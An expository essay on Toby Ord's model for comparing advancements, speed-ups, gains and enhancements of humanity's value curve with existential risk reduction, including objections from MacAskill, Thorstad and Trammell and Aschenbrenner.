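# Toby Ord on advancing progress versus reducing existential risk

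## How Ord measures the future, and four ways to change it

Longtermism is, roughly, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. In their edited volume *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) take the relevant future to stretch thousands or even millions of years ahead. People who accept this view must choose whether to work on advancing progress, so that humanity reaches a good future sooner, or on reducing existential risk, so that humanity is more likely to reach a good future at all. Existential risk is the risk of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or otherwise.

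In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, chapter 13 of a book published in September 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord draws humanity's value over time as a curve and works out what various changes to the curve are worth. He released a draft in July 2023 with a forum post of the same title. William MacAskill and other readers raised objections in the comments, and Ord answered them. Ord's summary of the published chapter, in Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025), lists the same four conclusions as the 2023 post.

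Others had addressed the question before Ord's chapter. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that every second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential human lives. He still considered safety far more important than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, and reducing existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, distinguished "speeding up development", which moves the world along the same path sooner, from "trajectory changes", which alter the path. Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), name both works as precedents. Ord adds a common unit for comparing such changes.

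### The area under the curve

Let t be time in years, with t = 0 the present. The height of the curve, v(t), is instantaneous value: the value humanity achieves per year at time t. It starts at the present level, v0, and stops at the final level, vτ, where τ is the duration of humanity's future. The total value of the future, V, is the area under the curve, and like any such area it equals the average height times the width:

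V = v̄τ

What the height measures depends on one's theory of value. For a classical utilitarian, it is total happiness at that moment minus total suffering. Someone else might add art, knowledge or the state of the environment, or subtract something for inequality. MacAskill asked whether "humanity" covered species that evolve from ours, uploaded minds or AI systems. In the 2023 discussion, Ord replied that it includes any worthy successors to *Homo sapiens* but excludes alien civilisations and any intelligent species that later evolves independently on Earth, except where human choices affect them.

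An example with invented numbers makes the formulas easier to follow. Suppose v0 = 1, vτ = 10, v̄ = 9 and τ = 1,000,000 years, about as long as a typical species lasts. The future is then worth 9 million units. The current century, at about one unit a year, is worth 100. The whole future is worth 90,000 times as much because it contains 10,000 centuries, each worth on average 9 times as much as this one. Ord thinks either factor could really be a billion or more. One of the many curves that fit these numbers climbs steadily from 1 to 10 over about 222,000 years and then stays at 10.

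### What the sums take for granted

Adding up the area makes sense only if value is at least roughly quantitative and can be assigned to particular times, so that the total value is the sum of the values at each time. Many theories in population ethics, which asks how the number of people and their wellbeing affect how good an outcome is, meet both conditions. These include the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, and the critical-level view, which counts only the wellbeing above some threshold in each life. An average view also qualifies if it averages wellbeing at each moment and adds those averages up over time.

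A view of value does not qualify if it takes a single average over everyone who ever lives, because the contribution of a life in the year 3000 would then depend on who lived in the year 300. Views on which extra people matter less as the total number who ever live grows do not qualify for the same reason.

Beckstead makes the same assumption, which he calls Period Independence, and defends it with a story. World leaders decide to build a system for deflecting asteroids, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that life on Earth was planted by a vast number of other people with wonderful lives, from a region of spacetime that nobody can now reach. The leaders conclude that the system matters much less than they had thought, because so much value has already existed. Beckstead finds this unreasonable, and it is hard to disagree. The story has less force against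 someone who cares about the shape of history, such as whether things get better or whether different eras are equal. Beckstead replies that a longer future would do well by some of those standards, and that where they matter, one should note a limitation and adjust for it.

Ord's calculations cover only value, so a reader who believes that certain freedoms or rules must be respected regardless of the consequences will have to weigh those separately.

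Ord applies no pure time preference, so a benefit counts the same whenever it occurs. Economists have good reasons to discount future money, since later recipients will probably be richer and get less out of each dollar, but those reasons do not apply to wellbeing itself. Beckstead borrows an example from Derek Parfit in which someone buries broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it, either 10 or 110 years later. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the earlier injury counts as more than a hundred times worse than the later one. Ord would treat the chance that humanity will not survive to enjoy a benefit as uncertainty about the length of the curve.

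Finally, Ord considers only finite futures and examines how the value of each change varies as τ grows. Without discounting, an endless future could contain infinite value, and we could no longer compare futures properly. The same problem can arise when the length is uncertain, because some probability distributions over finite lengths have an infinite average. Ord hopes that hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities, will deal with some of those cases.

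### Advancements

Working out what a change is worth would normally require knowing the whole curve, which nobody does. Ord avoids this problem by picking four simple changes whose value depends on only a few of the quantities above: shifting the curve sideways, squeezing it sideways, shifting it upwards and stretching it upwards.

An advancement shifts the curve sideways, so every later stage arrives earlier by some small time δt, say a year. The new curve is v*(t) = v(t + δt).

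To find its value, Ord divides the area under the curve into three parts. A is the thin strip under the next δt of the curve, B is the area from there to τ, and C is another thin strip just after τ, where the curve would have continued if humanity had not ended. By default, humanity gets A + B.

Suppose first that the end time is exogenous, meaning that the calendar fixes it, as with the sun burning out. Humanity then skips A, goes through B a year early and has a year left over for C. The new total is B + C, and the difference is C − A. Both strips are close to rectangles, with areas of about vτδt and v0δt, so

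δV ≈ (vτ − v0)δt

In the invented world, a one-year advancement is worth 10 − 1 = +9, because humanity in effect trades a year at today's level for a year at the final level. This is an approximation, but if value changes by less than 5% a year, the estimates for A and C are accurate to within 5% for advancements of up to a year.

The duration τ has dropped out, even though the change lasts for ever. The simple curve described earlier shows why. Being a year ahead makes each year of the 222,000-year climb better by about 0.00004 units, which adds up to 9 units over the whole climb. It makes no difference on the plateau, however long the plateau lasts.

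Now suppose that the end time is endogenous and moves earlier along with progress, as it might if some dangerous technology is going to destroy humanity soon after people invent it. Humanity skips A and never gets C. Only B remains:

δV ≈ −v0δt

The one-year advancement is now worth −1. Humanity goes through the same later stages for just as long as before, but spends one year less at the present level, which is a loss unless the present level is negative.

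If an advancement is temporary and lapses when the curve has reached height ve, its value is about (ve − v0)δt, whichever kind of end humanity faces. The best advancement would lapse at the curve's highest point. Ord reads Bostrom's paper as being about temporary advancements, in which people settle space earlier but the stars still burn out at the same time as before. Delays follow the same formulas with δt negative, so they are good in almost exactly the cases where advancements are bad.

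### Speed-ups

A speed-up permanently raises the pace of progress. The new curve is v*(t) = v(γt), where γ is slightly more than 1. At γ = 1.01, humanity does in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. The lead keeps growing, whereas a one-year advancement leaves humanity one year ahead for good. Ord included speed-ups partly to separate them from advancements, since people often use the same word for both. He declined a reader's suggestion to call them "accelerations" because the quantity that changes permanently is the speed.

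When the end time is exogenous, humanity runs through its whole default history in a fraction 1/γ of the time and spends the rest at roughly the final level. So

δV ≈ (vτ − v̄)(1 − 1/γ)τ

In the invented world, a 1% speed-up frees about 9,900 years. Humanity spends them at level 10 rather than the average of 9, so the speed-up is worth about +9,900. The value is positive because the final level, vτ, is above the average, v̄. If a world's best days came early and its last ones were poor, a speed-up with a fixed end date would do harm by lengthening the poor period.

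When the end time is endogenous, those 9,900 years disappear. Humanity experiences every level of value for slightly less time, and

δV = −v̄(1 − 1/γ)τ

which comes to about −89,100.

Ord's historical examples of speed-ups are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, each of which seems to have raised the pace of human progress by far more than 1%. MacAskill doubted that anything done today could raise the pace for the whole of the future. He argued that value will eventually reach a plateau or some hard limit on its growth, so an apparent speed-up is really an advancement. Ord answered that it is still a speed-up, but one that affects nothing after the plateau begins. The simple curve is consistent with this: the climb ends some 2,200 years early, and the entire +9,900 comes from the time before that. Still, Ord does not regard speed-ups as a promising goal and describes them as more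 of a theoretical tool.

### Gains and enhancements

The other two changes raise the curve and leave its timing alone. A gain adds a fixed amount at every moment, v*(t) = v(t) + δv, and is worth

δV = τδv

A gain of 0.01 in the invented world is worth 10,000. Saving a species from extinction could be an example of a gain, for someone who thinks a species' existence is good in itself and twice as good if it lasts twice as long. MacAskill pointed out that saving a species may also have a benefit that grows with the population instead of staying fixed, for instance if one in a billion future people would pay a dollar to see a live panda.

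Benefits that grow in that way belong under enhancements, which multiply the whole curve by a factor: v*(t) = γv(t). Their value is

δV = (γ − 1)v̄τ

A 1% enhancement is worth 90,000. At today's level of 1 it adds 0.01 a year, the same as the gain, but over the whole future it adds an average of 0.09 a year. Ord's leading candidate for an enhancement is an improvement in the values that guide humanity, made before those values become locked in. One smaller historical precedent is the US Constitution, which Beckstead mentions. A particular group of men wrote it, it could easily have turned out differently, and it is now hard to change. Beckstead also thinks it unlikely that the far future will inherit many of today's institutions exactly as they are, so the Constitution is a better example of the mechanism than of the time span.

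Doubling the length of the invented world, with v0, vτ and v̄ as before, sets advancements apart from everything else:

| Change | Value of the change | τ = 1 million years | τ = 2 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of 1 year, exogenous end | (vτ − v0)δt | +9 | +9 |
| Advancement of 1 year, endogenous end | −v0δt | −1 | −1 |
| Speed-up of 1%, exogenous end | (vτ − v̄)(1 − 1/γ)τ | about +9,900 | about +19,800 |
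| Speed-up of 1%, endogenous end | −v̄(1 − 1/γ)τ | about −89,100 | about −178,200 |
| Gain of 0.01 | τδv | +10,000 | +20,000 |
| Enhancement of 1% | (γ − 1)v̄τ | +90,000 | +180,000 |

The table does not show which change would do the most good for the effort, because it does not include how hard each would be to bring about. Real projects would also mix the four changes. Ord gives a general formula for such combinations, though he suspects it is more useful to analyze the changes separately.

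### Whether it would have happened anyway

The large numbers in the table hold only for contingent changes, meaning those that would never have happened without the action in question. Most improvements would have happened eventually. Beckstead notes that if Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later.

Speed-ups lose the most value under this test. Suppose the 1% speed-up would have begun in a hundred years anyway, and somebody starts it now. After a century at the faster pace, humanity is about one year ahead, and the lead stops growing because both histories then run at the same speed. Starting the speed-up early is therefore a one-year advancement, worth about 9 units with an exogenous end, compared with 9,900 for a speed-up that would never have happened otherwise.

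Ord thinks that the agricultural revolution was probably a case of this kind. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers brought forward something that would have happened anyway. Scholars disagree more about whether the industrial revolution would ever have happened if it had not started as it did. Ord's best candidate for a contingent speed-up is the phonetic alphabet, which people invented only once. A single invention is weaker evidence of contingency than it seems, because alphabets spread by borrowing, and neighbours who can borrow one have little reason to invent another.

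The value of a gain or an enhancement also depends on whether it would have happened later anyway. If the gain of 0.01 would have come after fifty years, bringing it about now is worth half a unit, not 10,000. Saving something irreplaceable from permanent destruction can pass this test, because no later generation could make up for the loss. An improvement can also pass if the world would otherwise be locked into going without it. MacAskill argued that such lock-in need not be dramatic, since future people may simply not want the improvement. For example, a society that cares about satisfying preferences might never switch to maximising happiness, even if happiness is what matters. Ord replied that a world permanently under the control of the wrong moral theory might already count as an existential catastrophe, and that a true enhancement would have to involve a smaller or only partial lock-in.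 Preventing an existential catastrophe passes the test much more easily than most attempts to improve the curve, because such catastrophes are irreversible by definition, or nearly so.

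## Why Ord ranks reducing existential risk above advancing progress

To compare advancements with existential risk, Ord needs a formula for the value of survival, and he gets one by simplifying heavily. He places all the existential risk of our own time at a single moment, now. If catastrophe strikes, the rest of the future is worth nothing. If it doesn't, humanity gets the whole area under the curve. An action that multiplies the chance of survival by γp is then worth

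δV = (γp − 1)v̄τ

In Ord's example, the chance of survival is 80% and some action raises it to 81%. That makes γp = 81/80 = 1.0125, so the action is worth 1.25% of the entire future. In the invented world, whose future is worth 9 million units, this comes to 112,500 units, while a one-year advancement is worth 9. Both figures are conditional on humanity surviving the near-term danger. Multiplying them by 0.8 gives the expected values before anyone knows the outcome, which are 90,000 and 7.2.

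The simplifications introduce little error. Ord thinks it is fairly accurate to treat near-term risk as a single moment so long as "our time" makes up less than 1% of the future. Some existential catastrophes would leave survivors and some value, but he thinks at most about a tenth of the value could remain, which would lower his estimate by only 10%.

### The break-even point

An advancement with an exogenous end beats a reduction in existential risk when

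(δt/τ) × (vτ − v0)/v̄ > γp − 1

In the invented world, vτ − v0 and v̄ are both 9, so the second fraction is 1. One year is a millionth of a million-year future, so advancing progress by a year is worth as much as raising the chance of survival by a millionth of its current value, say from 80% to 80.00008%. If the future lasts a billion years, the equivalent improvement is a thousand times smaller.

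Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve. Advancing everything by a year means a year's worth of scientific, technological, political and moral progress, which he suggests might take something like a year's work by everyone alive. Even a very good opportunity would probably advance progress by only days. In the 2023 discussion, he guessed that the small number of people working on existential risk had already reduced it by 0.0001%.

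MacAskill replied that some events could shift progress by far more than a year. A catastrophe that sent civilisation back to pre-industrial technology might delay it by thousands of years, and long stagnation might delay it by hundreds or thousands. Ord accepted this. In the invented world, preventing a thousand-year delay is worth about 9,000 units, the same as improving the chance of survival by one part in a thousand. That is enough to compete with many risk-reduction projects, though people don't usually count preventing a disaster as advancing progress.

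None of this applies to true speed-ups, whose value grows with τ just as the value of survival does. The objection to them is that it is hard to find one that would not have happened anyway.

### Other shapes of the future

The invented world spends most of its time on a plateau, which favors Ord's argument. To overturn the result, the final level would have to be far higher than the average. For a one-year advancement to match Ord's extra percentage point of survival on a million-year future, the difference between the final and initial levels, vτ − v0, would have to be 12,500 times the average, v̄. A temporary advancement could also overturn the result if it ended at the top of a very high and narrow peak.

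Exponential growth produces this kind of curve. Suppose value grows by 2% a year, either for ever or until a fixed end date. A one-year advancement then makes every future year 2% better, so it acts as a 2% enhancement. That is more than the 1.25% gain from Ord's extra percentage point of survival, because most of the value comes at the end. The last hundred years hold about 86% of it, however long the future is.

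Ord doubts that value will grow exponentially. A few centuries of exponential economic growth do not show that intrinsic value has grown exponentially, let alone that it could do so over very long periods. Such growth would also lead to absurd figures. At 2% a year, value after a million years would be today's value multiplied by a number with about 8,600 digits.

MacAskill agreed that such growth is very unlikely, but he gave it a probability above zero. A future with that growth would be so much more valuable than any other that it might account for most of the expected value, in which case advancements would be competitive with reducing existential risk. He added that he hated this argument because it lets extremely small probabilities determine the decision, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

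Ord's first answer was that the small probability also reduces the expected value of advancements. This seems too quick, because if exponential worlds hold nearly all the expected value, they also hold nearly all the value of survival. The small probability then cancels out, and the comparison is again between 2% and 1.25%. Ord also answered that growth even faster than exponential would make the problem worse, and that the problem reminded him of Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger gets someone's money by promising an astronomical reward with a tiny probability. He was not inclined to pursue such outcomes, but admitted he had no principled reason for refusing.

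If value comes from settling space, physical limits suggest slower growth, because people spreading outwards at a steady speed fill a volume that grows with the cube of time. If every new place adds a stream of value, the final level is about four times the average, and a one-year advancement is worth 4/τ of the future instead of 1/τ. This makes little difference when τ is a billion years.

The expansion of the universe also limits how far anyone can ever get. Ord puts the radius of the reachable region at 16.7 billion light years. Setting out a year late shortens that radius by about a light year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share lost is roughly 3 divided by the radius in light years, which Ord gives as about one part in five billion. If reaching the stars in that region is what matters, avoiding a year's delay is worth as much as reducing existential risk by one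 part in five billion, and Ord thinks avoiding the delay sounds a lot harder.

MacAskill argued that this figure is too low if other civilisations are also expanding. He used the "grabby aliens" model, in which civilisations spread quickly and keep whatever they reach first. Assuming that humanity meets its rivals in about a billion years, he calculated that it might lose about a millionth of its accessible resources for each year of delay, or 0.1% for a thousand-year delay. He thought this loss was too small to change anyone's priorities, though not negligible.

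Ord considers it more likely that humanity is alone in the region it can affect. He also used a similar model to estimate the loss from delay, and got a smaller figure than MacAskill's. If civilisations start an average of D light years apart and expand at a fraction f of the speed of light, a year's delay loses about 3f/D of the resources. With D at a billion and f close to 1, that is one part in 300 million, and a thousand-year delay loses about three parts in a million. To reach MacAskill's figure, civilisations would have to start only about 3 million light years apart. Ord called his calculation off-the-cuff, but even on MacAskill's figure, a one-year advancement would be no better than a one-in-a-million change in the chance of survival. The presence of other civilisations would also make humanity's survival less valuable, since they might use the same stars well.

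### What if the danger never passes?

David Thorstad, one of the editors of *Essays on Longtermism*, raises a more damaging objection in *High risk, low reward*. He argues that if existential risk is high in every century, humanity probably won't last long, so saving it from this century's dangers achieves much less. This weakens the case for working on existential risk, although people who think the risk is high usually take that as a reason to work on it.

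His simplest model, which he takes from Ord's earlier work, gives each century the same value. Call it c, and let r be the risk of extinction in each century. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect

c + c(1 − r) + c(1 − r)² + … = c/r

which counts this century and all those after it. Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risk as it was. The chance of getting through the century rises by fr. The action is therefore worth

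fr × c/r = fc

The risk r cancels out because a higher r means more danger to remove now but also a shorter future to save, and these effects balance exactly. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% cuts a 20% risk by a twentieth, so it is worth a twentieth of a century, or five years.

This is consistent with Ord's formula, which multiplies the improvement in survival by the value of the future. Thorstad disagrees with the assumption that the future is long. At a constant 20% risk per century, humanity can expect to last about 500 years in total if it survives this century, whether it could otherwise have lasted a million years or a billion.

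Thorstad objects to the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, for example, fighting poverty. The objection also weakens Ord's comparison with advancements, because a shorter future makes survival worth less but leaves the value of an advancement unchanged, as long as humanity still reaches the same final level. If value reaches its plateau fairly soon and the expected future is about 500 years instead of a million, a one-year advancement is worth as much as an improvement in survival of about one part in 500. Ord's percentage point is then worth about six one-year advancements instead of 12,500. His ranking still holds on these numbers, but the gap is small enough that the difficulty of each project could reverse it.

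Growth in value does not remove the problem. Thorstad calculates that with a 20% risk per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth as much as half a century at today's value if value grows linearly, 4.5 centuries if it grows with the square of time, and 60.5 centuries if it grows with the cube. With a 0.2% risk, these figures are 50, about 50,000 and about 75 million centuries. So the case for working on existential risk is strongest for people who think the risk is low.

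The usual reply is that humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils". On this view, new technologies have made the present unusually dangerous, but the risk will fall once people learn to manage them. Thorstad models this as N centuries at 20% risk, followed by a much lower risk for ever. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries as valuable as the present one.

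| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The reply therefore works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is extremely low. A later risk of 0.01% per century gives humanity about a million years, as in the invented world. Ord's version, with a single moment of danger, is the most favourable to the reply. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who faces it every day for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on surviving, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

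Thorstad finds the reasons for expecting such a steep fall in risk unconvincing. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks they explain too little about how this would happen or why it would reduce risk by so much. Uniting the world under one government would make leaders care about everyone's survival, but some countries already contain over 5% of the world's population, so this could increase leaders' concern by a factor of about twenty at most. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but not necessarily from an engineered disease, which could travel to Mars with the colonists. Ord puts all natural risk this century at one in 10,000, against a total existential risk of one in six.

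The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that nobody has to believe in the time of perils for it to matter, because even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. On Thorstad's figures, a 1% credence in the most favourable entry of the table, with the other 99% on constant risk, makes the action worth about 1.7 centuries instead of 0.1. Thorstad, in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" and notes that it does not directly contest his doubts about the evidence.

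Chappell's reply still seems a good one. Like MacAskill's argument about exponential growth, it multiplies a small probability by a large value, but 1% is far larger than the probabilities that worried MacAskill and Ord. The reply also doesn't require risk to fall suddenly. One reader who had argued against Chappell in the comments on *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* withdrew the objection after realising that the risk in the Nth century need only shrink in proportion to 1/N. If the risk is 20% in this century, 10% in the next, 6.7% in the one after and so on, humanity has about a 14% chance of lasting a million years. Anyone confident that the future is short would have to rule out even this gradual decline.

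### Making the future better instead of safer

An enhancement has the same formula as an improvement in survival, so a 1.25% enhancement would also be worth 112,500 in the invented world. Ord's preference for reducing existential risk therefore depends on his view that lasting enhancements are harder to find. MacAskill thought the chapter gave enhancements "short shrift", given that future people may not want better values. Ord would count a large enough lock-in of the wrong values as an existential catastrophe. He said he was most excited about reducing existential risk, with enhancements second.

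If bad enough values count as an existential catastrophe, some work on values is also work on existential risk, and part of the disagreement is about terminology. The rest is substantive, because Ord estimates that an existential catastrophe leaves at most about a tenth of the future's value. A lock-in that halved humanity's potential would not qualify, although preventing it would be enormously valuable.

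MacAskill took this further in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought. In the opening essay, *Introducing Better Futures*, he treats the value of the future as the product of Surviving, the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century, and Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve. To illustrate, he sets Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, close to his own views. Eliminating all existential risk would then gain 20% × 10% = 2% of the best feasible future. Raising Flourishing to its maximum would gain 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising it from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

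*The basic case for better futures*, a supplement by MacAskill and Trammell (2025), adds a reason to think that formulas like Ord's overstate the value of survival. A world that needs saving is probably badly run in other ways. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, Flourishing is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, and expected Flourishing falls to 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe is then worth about a fifth of what the 10% average suggests. In Ord's terms, v̄ should be the average level in the worlds where the effort prevents a catastrophe.

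The 36-fold gap assumes that either problem could be solved completely, which nobody can do. It also depends on the guess that a surviving humanity will achieve only a tenth of what it could. MacAskill and Trammell concede that their case is weakest on tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort would bring. For example, someone can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic without anyone's permission, but setting rules for space would take laws and probably treaties. MacAskill concludes only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable.

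MacAskill and Guive Assadi develop the practical point in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which argues against Bostrom's "maxipok" principle that altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. They imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future 5% worse for ever through permanent authoritarian control. Under maxipok, altruists should favour this government, even though it would lower the expected value of the future in the example from 8.91 million to 8.55 million. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, objected that Bostrom had offered the principle as a rule of thumb at best. Ord's formulas lead to the same conclusion as MacAskill and Assadi's, since they count a 5% loss of value and a 5% loss of survival probability equally.

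This dispute does not strengthen the case for advancements. MacAskill wants to change where humanity ends up, and he broadly agreed with what Ord said about getting there sooner.

### Whether effects last

Vasco Grilo, another participant in the discussion under Ord's post, asked whether Ord planned to empirically test his framework, which considers changes that last as long as humanity does. Grilo thought that where researchers can measure an intervention's effects accurately, as in global health, those effects fade to nothing within decades or, at most, centuries.

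An advancement or enhancement would be worth far less if its effect faded. In the invented world, a one-year advancement that lapsed after 300 years would be worth about 0.012 units instead of 9, because value would have risen so little by then. A 1% enhancement that lasted 300 years would be worth about 3 units instead of 90,000. Extinction would not fade, because nobody would be left to undo it.

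Ord replied that most interventions have no such permanent effects and aren't meant to. Some changes clearly do last, such as the introduction of electrical household goods, which did not exist before the nineteenth century and may now be around for as long as humanity is. It is harder to say what would have happened without a particular pioneer, since somebody else would probably have made James Clerk Maxwell's discoveries later. But the discoveries that built on them would have come later too, and Ord doubted that the delay would disappear until people had discovered practically everything that follows from electromagnetism. Grilo asked why it would not shrink to almost nothing well before that. Ord had already allowed that the effect could diminish over time, and his chapter offers a permanent advancement only as one possible model of what an invention does. His ranking does not depend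 on this model, because even if advancements did last for ever, reducing existential risk would still beat them in a wide range of circumstances.

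## Whether advancing progress could bring humanity's end closer

In a short essay, *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord questioned whether advancing progress is worthwhile at all, even if it is worth less than reducing existential risk. The usual argument for progress is that science, technology and values have made people's lives longer, freer and more prosperous, so quality of life rises over time. If a burst of faster progress puts everything a year ahead, later years will generally be better than they would have been.

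This argument assumes that the curve never ends. On an endless curve, there is always another year to bring forward. Ord compares this to a Ponzi scheme, in which people in year t receive the benefits of year t + 1 and the debt passes to later years forever. On a finite curve, the result depends on whether advancing progress also brings the end forward. If it does, humanity just loses a year at today's level, which Ord writes as −v0δt. He compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

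Ord's examples of exogenous endings are the sun burning out and natural catastrophes, such as a supervolcanic eruption or an asteroid impact. His examples of endogenous endings are a gradual build-up of bad features like bureaucracy or decadence, using up resources too early, and human-made catastrophes, such as nuclear war. The argument also applies to endings other than extinction, such as a permanent totalitarian regime that made life worse than it is today, if progress brought them about sooner.

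Ord does not try to settle which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he is "not arguing that advancing progress is a bad thing". He argues that the historical evidence doesn't bear on the question, because we would expect to see centuries of improving lives whether or not progress was also shortening the future. He also thinks that discounting future wellbeing would not save the usual argument, because the case for progress would then rest on impatience.

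### How likely a fixed end has to be

Let p be the probability that humanity's end is exogenous. The expected value of an advancement is then

p(vτ − v0)δt − (1 − p)v0δt = (pvτ − v0)δt

which is positive when p > v0/vτ. In the invented world, where final years are ten times as good as present ones, a 10% chance of an exogenous end is enough. At even odds, a one-year advancement is worth +4. Ord gives the 10% figure in a footnote and calls this a promising way to save the expected value of progress.

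The level vτ is the final level in futures with an exogenous end, which may be unusually high. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, an undated reply to Ord, argues that a civilisation that avoids destroying itself has probably spread widely, governed itself well and had more time to grow. It concludes that we should bet on progress, but concedes that endogenous endings might be 15 times as likely while futures with exogenous endings were only 10 times as valuable. That comparison uses the wrong quantity, because the value of an advancement depends on the final level, not the future's total value. At odds of 15 to 1, p is 1/16, so final years would have to be more than 16 times as good as present ones. This seems a modest requirement for a civilisation spread across many star systems.

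### Skipping danger or meeting it sooner

These sums leave out the strongest reply to Ord, which is that progress may carry humanity through a dangerous period faster. Suppose that humanity faces a hazard rate of h this year and, if it survives, has a future worth V ahead of it. By default it can expect v0 + (1 − h)V. If an advancement lets it skip the year and the danger with it, it gets V. The difference is

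hV − v0

In the invented world, V is 9,000,000, so avoiding a 0.1% risk is worth 9,000, compared with a loss of 1. Avoiding even a risk of one in nine million would offset the loss.

The reply works only if skipping the year also avoids the risk. It does for what Bostrom calls state risk, which accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. If every year of nuclear standoff carries some chance of war, a shorter standoff is safer. But skipping a year doesn't reduce transition risk, which comes from passing through a change, whenever that happens. If a new weapon is likely to destroy humanity soon after someone invents it, inventing it a year earlier doesn't make that less likely. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the same distinction to AI: slowing down adds months of state risk and leaves the risk of each step forward unchanged.

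The value of a one-year advancement in the invented world therefore depends on what happens to this year's 0.1% risk:

| Source of this year's risk | What the advancement does to it | Humanity's eventual end | Value of the advancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar, as with an asteroid | Nothing | Exogenous | about +9 |
| A step in progress | Humanity meets it a year sooner | Endogenous | −1 |
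| A condition that progress will end | Humanity skips it | Endogenous | about +9,000 |

Ord mentions all three possibilities in his footnotes and adds that the real hazard rate could be a sum of parts, only some of which depend on progress.

The large figure in the last row depends on the danger passing. If humanity faced the same hazard rate and the same level of value every year forever, V would equal v0/h, and the gain hV would cancel the loss of v0, because skipping a year would only bring humanity to another year just like it.

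Progress might also protect humanity from natural disasters sooner. Ord replies that natural risk is small, while progress seems to be adding larger risks. Researchers have used the long survival of humans and other mammals to estimate that natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year. Ending that risk a year sooner would be worth at most about 10 units in the invented world.

### Models in which faster growth is safer

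*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the most developed case that faster progress lets humanity avoid some danger. In its simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and technology passes through each level once. The cumulative risk, X, is the sum of each level's hazard rate times the years spent at that level, and the probability of survival is e^(−X).

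Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year during a period of progress that would take a hundred years at the current pace, and negligible afterwards. Then X, the total hazard, is 0.1, and humanity has a 90.5% chance of survival. If progress is twice as fast, the period lasts only fifty years, so X falls to 0.05 and the chance of survival rises to 95.1%. Faster progress can lower the total hazard even if it raises the hazard rate in the short run by bringing humanity to dangerous levels of progress sooner.

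If the hazard rate never falls far enough, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain. A temporary burst of progress then cannot make survival less likely, but it could still do harm on Ord's measure by making the catastrophe happen sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster growth can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in such cases.

Their second model gives a reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. A planner decides what share of potential consumption society gives up for safety. In their simulation, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard rate, while giving up half of consumption cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology but kept its consumption the same would therefore halve its hazard rate. Early on, people are poor and the planner gives up nothing, so risk rises. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival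 matters more, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety and risk eventually falls. Economists call such a rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

Humanity has a chance of lasting survival in this model only if the value of an extra unit of consumption falls by more than 1% when consumption rises by 1%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5%, which they consider a central estimate. They also assume 2% annual growth, a 2% discount rate and a present hazard rate of about 0.1% a year, which starts to fall roughly 25 years from now. Humanity's chance of survival from today is then about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead removes ten years of risk and raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

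In the invented world, this ten-year advancement would be worth about 100,000 units, nearly as much as Ord's extra percentage point of survival. But by his estimate, it might take ten years' work by everyone alive. So even if the model overturned Ord's doubt about whether advancements are good, he could still be right that reducing existential risk is the better use of effort.

Thorstad had criticised a 2020 version by Aschenbrenner alone. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, that version made consumption the source of existential risk, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The 2024 model lets technology raise the hazard rate directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it survives the criticism.

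The assumption that policy is optimal is harder to accept. The planner may care little about the distant future, but still has to weigh safety against consumption correctly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work by Shulman and Thornley arguing that governments are far from doing so. They also give an example in which faster growth is disastrous because safety measures improve only with the passage of time, however fast technology advances. The hazard rate at time t is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is 13.5%. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

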